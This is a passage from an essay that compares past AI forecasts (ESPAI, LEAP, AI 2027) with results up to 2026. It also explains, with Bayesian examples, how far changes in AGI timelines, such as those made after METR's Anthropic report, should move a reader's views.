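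All four results reflect the same improvement in language models, so they aren't independent mistakes. The participants didn't underestimate every technology, though, and greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a typical individual did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The institute found no link between accuracy on these questions and opinions about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Doing well on the olympiad question may therefore not help much in judging whose long-range forecasts to trust.

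The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The figure for 2030 was 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the September proof alone doesn't show that the panel was wrong. But the panel was also too cautious on other questions.

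When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, he forecast that the best system would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists' forecasts were lower. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and in September 2026 it reached 94%, close to the 97% Todd had expected for 2030.

On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert in late 2025 expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this apparent five-year jump was based on only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different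 problems in total. The experts' forecasts were equivalent to about two problems solved in 2026 and five by the end of 2030. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the best score at the end of 2025.

The forecasts of task length were closer. The research organization METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of work for a human expert, before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%. In April 2026 the best figure was an hour and a half. For the end of the year, the panel's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3.

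On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Todd writes that in April AI had already reached the three hours most people expected, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the May date. In either case, the result passed the public's median and fell a little short of the other two medians, with more than seven months left.

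Todd concludes that, in general, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts somewhat less. The tournament results support this, but on the task-length question superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did. They predicted that AI would reliably complete eight-hour tasks in 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### A badly framed question

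LEAP's panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each one as the best match. Their estimate for rapid progress, 23%, is the most quoted number from LEAP, though it doesn't measure forecasting accuracy. News reports instead said that experts had given rapid progress a 23% chance, and Gizmodo used the figure to contrast the experts with the heads of AI companies.

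The share of the panel expected to pick an answer can be very different from the probability that it will be the most popular answer. Suppose every panelist is sure that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" in 2030, 28% "slow" and 49% "moderate". The average answer for "rapid" is then 23%, although nobody sees any chance that it will be the most popular choice. One of the panel's forecasters admitted misreading the question this way.

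Critics also objected to the choice of descriptions. "Slow" was the lowest option, yet it included AI that could do much of the work of a research assistant or a software engineer, so anyone who expected less had no option that matched their view. A defender of the survey replied that panelists gave the slow option only 28%, so they can't have found it wildly ambitious. The critic answered that people's answers to one question can't show how they would have answered a better one. That is right in principle, and the Forecasting Research Institute could find out by adding a fourth option. It revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after the criticism.

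The flaw doesn't affect the questions about FrontierMath, coding or task length, which asked for a number that anyone could later look up.

### Forecasters who were about right

One group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, surveyed 421 people about the year ahead. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

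| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
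| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath a year ahead. Most LEAP panelists gave a lower figure, even though they were asked several months later and about a date a year further off. On this question, people who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it were more accurate than a panel of eminent experts. But even they expected little more than half the revenue that the companies earned.

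These forecasters also overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern about AI, so the claim in Todd's title that "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong for 2025. Those who expected human-level AI later forecast very slightly better than those who expected it soonest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Forecasts that were too early

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Reading scans is only part of the job, but Hinton generalized from that task to the whole occupation. His forecast for radiology was much too early, even though he had told Bostrom in 2015 that he expected AI in general no sooner than 2070.

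Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That was plainly too early. In April 2026, the best system METR had measured could still reliably do only software tasks that take an expert up to about an hour and a half. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and that forecast has another year to run. Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what company leaders promise in six months arrives in six to 18 months.

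The most detailed forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In February 2026, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared its predictions for 2025 with the results in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and put measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen and a half months. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which shortens that to sixteen months.

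These percentages average results that varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew to a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

Progress on task length kept up with the curve that Lifland and Kokotajlo had meant to publish, but was only two-thirds as fast as the curve they did publish, which contained an error. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of first grouping them by subject, raises the 2025 figure from about 65% to 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower, less flattering figure.

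Even 65% is close for such an aggressive forecast, and some later figures have exceeded the forecast. According to Todd, the largest AI company in the scenario was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output and jobs by now, and so far they have been right. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The survey predates the strongest models of 2026, and executives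 may not notice small effects, but large ones would have been hard to miss.

### How large the errors were

The researchers' worst mistakes were about problems that a computer can generate and grade by itself, such as proofs, programs and exam questions, where progress after about 2022 was faster than nearly all of them expected. Their forecasts were about right for the 2016 milestones overall, but too early for household robots and several games. People who expected AI to change the wider economy quickly have mostly been too early as well.

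The errors vary in size as well as direction. Experts' forecast for the olympiad was about five years too late. Their median forecast of 2054 for the Millennium problems was about 28 years too late, the largest error in any of these comparisons. Researchers had put this task further away than any other on the 2023 list, but it happened before many that they expected within ten years.

None of this means they forecast centuries. An event forecast to be 30 years away can happen at most 30 years early, so an event can happen a century early only if the forecast was for at least a century. No forecast from the milestone questions was that long. The longest wait in Levermore's table is for machines that could both think up and prove theorems good enough for the top journals. The median researcher in 2016 gave that an even chance within 50 years and a 90% chance within 90.

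The combined forecast that exceeded a century, which put machines able to do every occupation 122 years away, can't be scored yet. AI has solved two Millennium problems, but that doesn't mean machines can do the work of a nurse or a plumber.

Errors can also sound larger as ratios. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take 30 years to solve a problem that it solved in 21 months, so the predicted wait was about 17 times as long as the actual one. That was a very bad forecast, but someone who hears only "17 times" could easily picture a date much later than the predicted 2054.

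## How much weight a change in forecasts deserves

Changes in forecasts, like errors, can look larger or smaller depending on how people measure them. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the ESPAI, researchers' 50% year moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Both groups had seen the same new chatbots, so the larger number doesn't mean that researchers learned almost four times as much about occupations. Knowing how a sensible forecaster's opinions should change over time helps in deciding how far to follow a revised forecast.

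### The rule for changing a probability

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 but is sure they will give 60% a year from now. They should give 60% today, because they already expect to settle on that number when they are better informed. More generally, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Statisticians call someone who follows this rule a Bayesian.

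The rule allows people to predict which way their opinion will probably move, as long as the average expected change is zero, though people often think it forbids this. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election. That person should expect to be even surer after opening the newspaper. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points, which averages to zero.

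The rule also limits how often large changes can happen. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance can expect at most a 50% chance of later raising that figure to 20%. If the chance were higher, those cases alone would bring the average of their later forecasts above 10%. In general, the chance that a probability will grow to *x* times its present size is at most 1/*x*.

All this applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2046, but not to a 50% year. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives 2046 as the 50% year and thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year if it hasn't already. The yearly chance is then about 3.4%, because 0.966 to the 20th power is about 0.5. If AGI has not arrived by 2036 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the yearly chance is still 3.4%, so the median wait is still 20 years and the 50% year is now 2056.

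The forecaster can repeat "twenty years" a decade later, moving the date by ten years, without making a mistake. In 2026 the chance of AGI by 2046 was 50%. By 2036, if AGI hasn't arrived, that chance has fallen to 29.3%. But in 2026 there was also a 29.3% chance that AGI would arrive within ten years, which would have raised the figure to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.293 × 1 + 0.707 × 0.293 = 0.5, which matches the original forecast.

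### Why years are a poor measure of evidence

Few forecasters are sure of the yearly chance that AGI arrives. Suppose one of them thinks we live in either a slow world, where the median wait for AGI is 100 years, or a fast world, where it is 15, and that the yearly chance is constant in each. If the forecaster gives the fast world a probability *w*, the chance that AGI has not arrived after *t* years is *w* × 2^(−*t*/15) + (1 − *w*) × 2^(−*t*/100). The overall median is the *t* that makes this equal to one half.

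| Chance of the fast world | Odds, fast to slow | Median wait | Chance of AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 to 16 | 91.5 years | 16% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 70.1 years | 22% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 33.9 years | 37% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 19.5 years | 51% |
| 94% | 16 to 1 | 16.1 years | 58% |

A forecaster moves down one row after seeing something four times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, which multiplies the odds of the fast world by four. Although the evidence is equally strong at every step, it cuts 36 years from the median when the forecaster starts at 20%, under 15 years at 50%, and little more than three at 80%.

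The chance of AGI within 20 years, in the last column, changes more evenly. It rises by 14 points at each of the two middle steps and by about 7 points at the first and last, where the forecaster is already fairly sure which world they are in. The change in the probability for a fixed date is therefore a better guide to how much someone has learned than the number of years their median moved.

Experts who had been unsure all along could move their median by decades on 4-to-1 evidence, which is only moderately strong. They need not have been foolish before or have seen anything decisive since. But a fall from 70 years to 34 would make a much better headline than a fall from 34 to 19.5, and it could easily lead people to say that experts once thought AGI was most of a century away and then abandoned that view.

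A lack of progress has the opposite effect. If the forecaster starts with a 50% chance of the fast world and ten years pass without AGI, that chance falls to 40%, because AGI would have been more likely to arrive by then in the fast world. The median wait grows from 34 years to 43, and because ten years have already passed, the forecast date moves 19 years later.

### A test for changing one's mind too much

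Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the rule into a test that you can apply without knowing what the forecaster should have believed. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability *p*. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. On average, a Bayesian's total movement should equal the fall in uncertainty.

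The proof is short. When a probability goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). Since the forecaster knows *p* at the start and *q* equals *p* on average, the expression averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone waiting to see whether two coin tosses both come up heads, which has a 25% chance. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. The initial uncertainty was 0.25 × 0.75, also 0.1875.

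Someone's yearly forecasts of AGI by 2035 might be 10%, 30%, 15% and 50%. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.1225, which add up to 0.185. On average, uncertainty should fall by about that much, but this person's rose by 0.16, from 0.09 to 0.25.

That looks bad, but a single series like this proves nothing, because the two quantities have to match only on average. A Bayesian who starts at 10% can reach 50% up to one time in five. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that total movement would have to exceed 1.64 before we could call one series starting at 10% irrational with 95% confidence. The total movement in this series is about a ninth of that.

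Their main test therefore combines many series, and they advise using it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take 17 series as changeable as this one. The series should also be independent, so 17 people's forecasts of AGI by 2035 would not be enough, because they would all be reacting to the same events.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal trait. Prices on a large sports-betting market came close to passing the test.

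The test doesn't work for dates, because they have no fixed scale. Moving a forecast from 2070 to 2030 is a modest change for someone who thought any year this century was plausible, but an enormous one for someone who had been almost sure of the 2070s. The test is also best at catching people who keep swinging back toward 50%, whereas the usual complaint about AI experts is that they drift steadily in one direction. Augenblick and Rabin say other tests would be better at detecting drift.

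### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has published an unusually full record of how its members' forecasts have changed. The table shows Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI, mostly from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

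| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

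The early entries are less reliable than the rest. Lifland worked out Kokotajlo's first two medians from the 30% and 40% chances Kokotajlo had given for human-level AI by 2040. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI. The apparent twenty-year drop during 2020 may be partly due to this change of question.

Every change in Kokotajlo's recorded median through the end of 2022 was toward an earlier date, as was every change in Lifland's through April 2025. In both cases the next change was toward a later date, so the direction of past changes didn't predict it. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half.

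Several newspapers exaggerated Kokotajlo's change by comparing different statistics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared in April 2025. The scenario was set in 2027 partly because he still considered that the single most likely year. The Washington Post later compared this most likely year with his new median, which made the revision look about a year larger. The Guardian and others compared 2027 with the output of the group's new model, which used Lifland's assumptions by default, and implied that this output was Kokotajlo's view.

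The forecasts changed for different reasons, and only some of those reasons were new evidence about AI. In 2022, Lifland moved his forecast earlier after badly underestimating how well AI would do on two benchmarks. In July 2025, he moved it later, partly because the group had corrected its forecasting model.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) moved their dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier. New results suggested that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought. But Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered, from three years to one, the task length he thought AI would need to reach to automate coding. His forecast therefore changed partly because he interpreted the measurements differently.

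### The November report on Anthropic

A much larger revision came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

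Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the report the biggest single reason for changing their forecasts. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74). All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They define this as when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

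They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update noted that Kokotajlo's forecast for the same event had just gone from 25% to 23%. If his new figure is in the group's range, he treated everything he learned between August and November as evidence favoring arrival before 2028 by between 1.8 to 1 and 6.2 to 1. A Bayesian who starts at 23% has at most a 66% chance of ever reaching 35% and at most a 35% chance of ever reaching 65%. So the change was large, but not large enough to show that his August forecast was unreasonable.

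It is harder to tell whether METR's findings justified the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Using 1.4 instead of 2 would lower the part due to AI from 1.7 to about 1.3. Outsiders cannot redo the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

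Lifland and colleagues stress their surprise. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. But a noisy estimate of 1.7 is less surprising than a true value of 1.7. Suppose METR would produce such an estimate 80% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 20% of the time if it were smaller. A 4% chance would then rise only to about 14%. That figure is probably too low, because the forecasters had always allowed for their model being wrong and would have started above 4%. Still, the uncertainty in METR's estimate should have made them less surprised.

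### Hassabis's shorter and shorter range

In March 2025, Demis Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that by October 2026 he was saying two to three years and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Earlier that year he had said three to five years, though news outlets disagree about exactly what he said when.

The middle of his range fell from 7.5 years away to 2.5, but about a year and a half of that drop was just time passing. The predicted date moved by about three and a half years, from late 2032 to early 2029. The ranges don't show how likely he thinks AGI is to arrive within them, so we can't work out how strong his evidence was.

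Hassabis has suggested testing for AGI by checking whether a system trained only on knowledge from before 1912 could derive general relativity. That is a hard test, which makes the short range more striking. He also sees his company's unreleased models. But in Kanchwala's account he gave no specific evidence for the change, and he leads a company with AI products to sell. Someone who trusts his judgment should probably move somewhat toward his view, but can't check how much of it comes from inside knowledge.

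### The argument for going further than the forecasters

If experts keep revising in the same direction, they may be reacting too little to the evidence each time. Suppose the evidence justifies a move from 20% to 60%, but a cautious forecaster closes only half the remaining gap each year, going to 40%, then 50%, then 55%. Someone who noticed the habit could do better by going straight to 60% after the first change.

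In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that many people who revised their dates after the METR report "should have made a lot of these updates months ago." AI companies had been describing their faster progress for some time.

Carlsmith describes how this happened to him, even though he follows AI closely. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but using the new ones still shook him because he had known this only in the abstract. He had made a similar mistake with numbers. In 2021, he gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI were built. When he imagined facing such machines, he realized he would be far more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

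If a forecaster already expects next year's models to be much better, seeing them improve as expected should not change their AGI forecast much. If they think that improvement would change their forecast, they should revise it now.

However, a run of changes in one direction does not prove that someone has made Carlsmith's mistake. In the example with a constant yearly chance, the 50% year moved later every year that AGI failed to arrive, and every move was correct. Carlsmith describes a similar case, suggested by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be deadly. If the river is safe, a sign halfway there will say so. The risk of death starts at 8% and will probably rise to 10%, because the sign will probably not be there.

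Economists have found the same pattern in professional forecasts of interest rates and economic growth: the forecasts are biased, and the direction of a revision helps predict the next error. But *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) shows that Bayesian forecasters would produce these patterns too if they had to learn how the economy works from limited data. In hindsight they would seem slow to adjust, but at the time they could not have known which direction their errors would take. People forecasting AGI have even less to learn from, since it has never happened.

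Experiments also give no general reason to go further than a forecaster's revision. The geopolitical forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's data revised their forecasts too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too strongly to weak evidence and too weakly to strong evidence. That would be a reason to discount small monthly changes and perhaps to go beyond a forecaster's response to a major discovery. But an outsider would first have to judge how strong the evidence is, and someone who can do that has little need for the forecaster's revision.

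Even people who think forecasters under-react don't always favor larger updates. Mowshowitz worried that some people had overreacted to the METR report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at a little under 50%, below the AI Futures Project's forecast. Carlsmith also warns against moving "all the way". If a candidate has risen steadily in the polls to a 95% chance of winning, that rise is no reason to put the chance at 100%.

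AI forecasts haven't moved steadily in one direction, either. The ESPAI respondents whom researchers questioned again in 2019 gave later dates than they had in 2016, and the AI Futures Project's members moved their forecasts later during 2025. Forecasts have also been wrong in both directions, too late for mathematics and too early for household robots.

### Many forecasters, one piece of news

The METR report also shows how a single piece of evidence can produce many revised forecasts. The day after it appeared, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the study or seen the redacted parts. The AI Futures Project published new forecasts four days later. By 18 November Mowshowitz was discussing new predictions by the AI safety researcher Paul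 Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030.

Someone who hears all these people might think several experts had independently found reasons to expect AGI sooner. Suppose the report is 4-to-1 evidence for the fast world in the earlier example, and a reader starts by giving that world a 20% probability. Counting the report once raises the probability to 50% and gives a median wait of 34 years. Counting it again because a second forecaster cites it gives 80% and 19.5 years, and counting it a third time gives 94% and 16 years. The rise from 50% to 94% comes entirely from counting the same evidence more than once.

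Forecasters also influence one another directly. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for help with modelling. Greenblatt had also influenced Kokotajlo, who announced a later date in August 2025 after talking with him. Lifland said he moved his date from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he had spent time around people with earlier dates. Three years before, he had discounted early forecasts because he thought the field attracted people inclined to make them.

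We can estimate how much difference this influence made in one case. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives a simple method for predicting when AI will automate coding. It starts from how much AI multiplies the speed of software engineers, which Kokotajlo put at 2, and treats a multiplier of 20 as the point of automation. The method assumes that the multiplier minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. This quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings.

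Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which gives a date of November 2027 under Kokotajlo's method. He used five months instead, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt, and got May 2028. The longer figure may well have been a wise choice, since staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but it means that Kokotajlo's date already partly reflects Lifland's opinion.

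Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date for automated coding whether he used task lengths, engineers' speed or company revenue. These inputs were fairly different, so the agreement is some evidence for that date. But he chose the assumptions for all three methods, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. In November, several of the group's new methods relied on data from the same company.

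People with the same evidence can still reach different conclusions. In August, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. One reader of the AI Futures Project's update said that if the two could not persuade each other, outsiders had little reason to change their minds. Another found the disagreement itself interesting. The disagreement does at least show that they weren't simply copying each other, and it gives outsiders a better idea of how uncertain the date is than a single agreed figure would.

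Changes in wording can shift forecasts even when the forecasters are independent. In the 2023 ESPAI, asking for years instead of probabilities moved the date for tasks by 17 years, more than the drop since 2022. That drop is informative only because AI Impacts used both formats in both rounds. The AI Futures Project found a similar problem in August 2026, when its members realized that some of them had been forecasting when AI milestones would actually happen, and others when they would happen if nobody slowed development down. They chose the second for future forecasts, which by itself could make a date earlier.

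Forecasters may also be talking about different events. Mowshowitz lists several things people mean by "timelines", from AI taking over AI research to the point where humans can no longer change course. Someone who gives a date for AGI and later gives one for automated research can appear to have revised their forecast by years.

### How to use a revised forecast

The most useful thing to know about a revised forecast is its cause. A new measurement, a different assumption, a corrected mistake and a colleague's opinion each deserve a different response. A new measurement deserves weight according to how much more likely it would be if AGI were close than if it were far away. People who already knew about the measurement should change their own forecasts only if the forecaster understood it better than they did.

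When several forecasters change their minds in the same month, it is worth checking whether they cite the same source. If they do, that source counts as one piece of evidence, and each forecaster adds only their own judgment of it. Those judgments still have some value, because five careful readers may be better than one at noticing a report's flaws.

A comparison between an old forecast and a new one should use the same people, the same question and the same statistic. Where possible, it should also use the probability of an event by a fixed year. If only the predicted number of years until the event is available, the comparison should add the time between the forecasts to the later one.

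Finally, the ESPAI's date for tasks fell from 2060 to 2047 in one round, but that is no reason to expect it to fall to 2034 in the next. The researchers who answered in 2023 already knew about the chatbots that had probably changed their minds. Unless there is evidence that they gave the chatbots too little weight, 2047 is a better summary of what they knew than any earlier date extrapolated from the trend.
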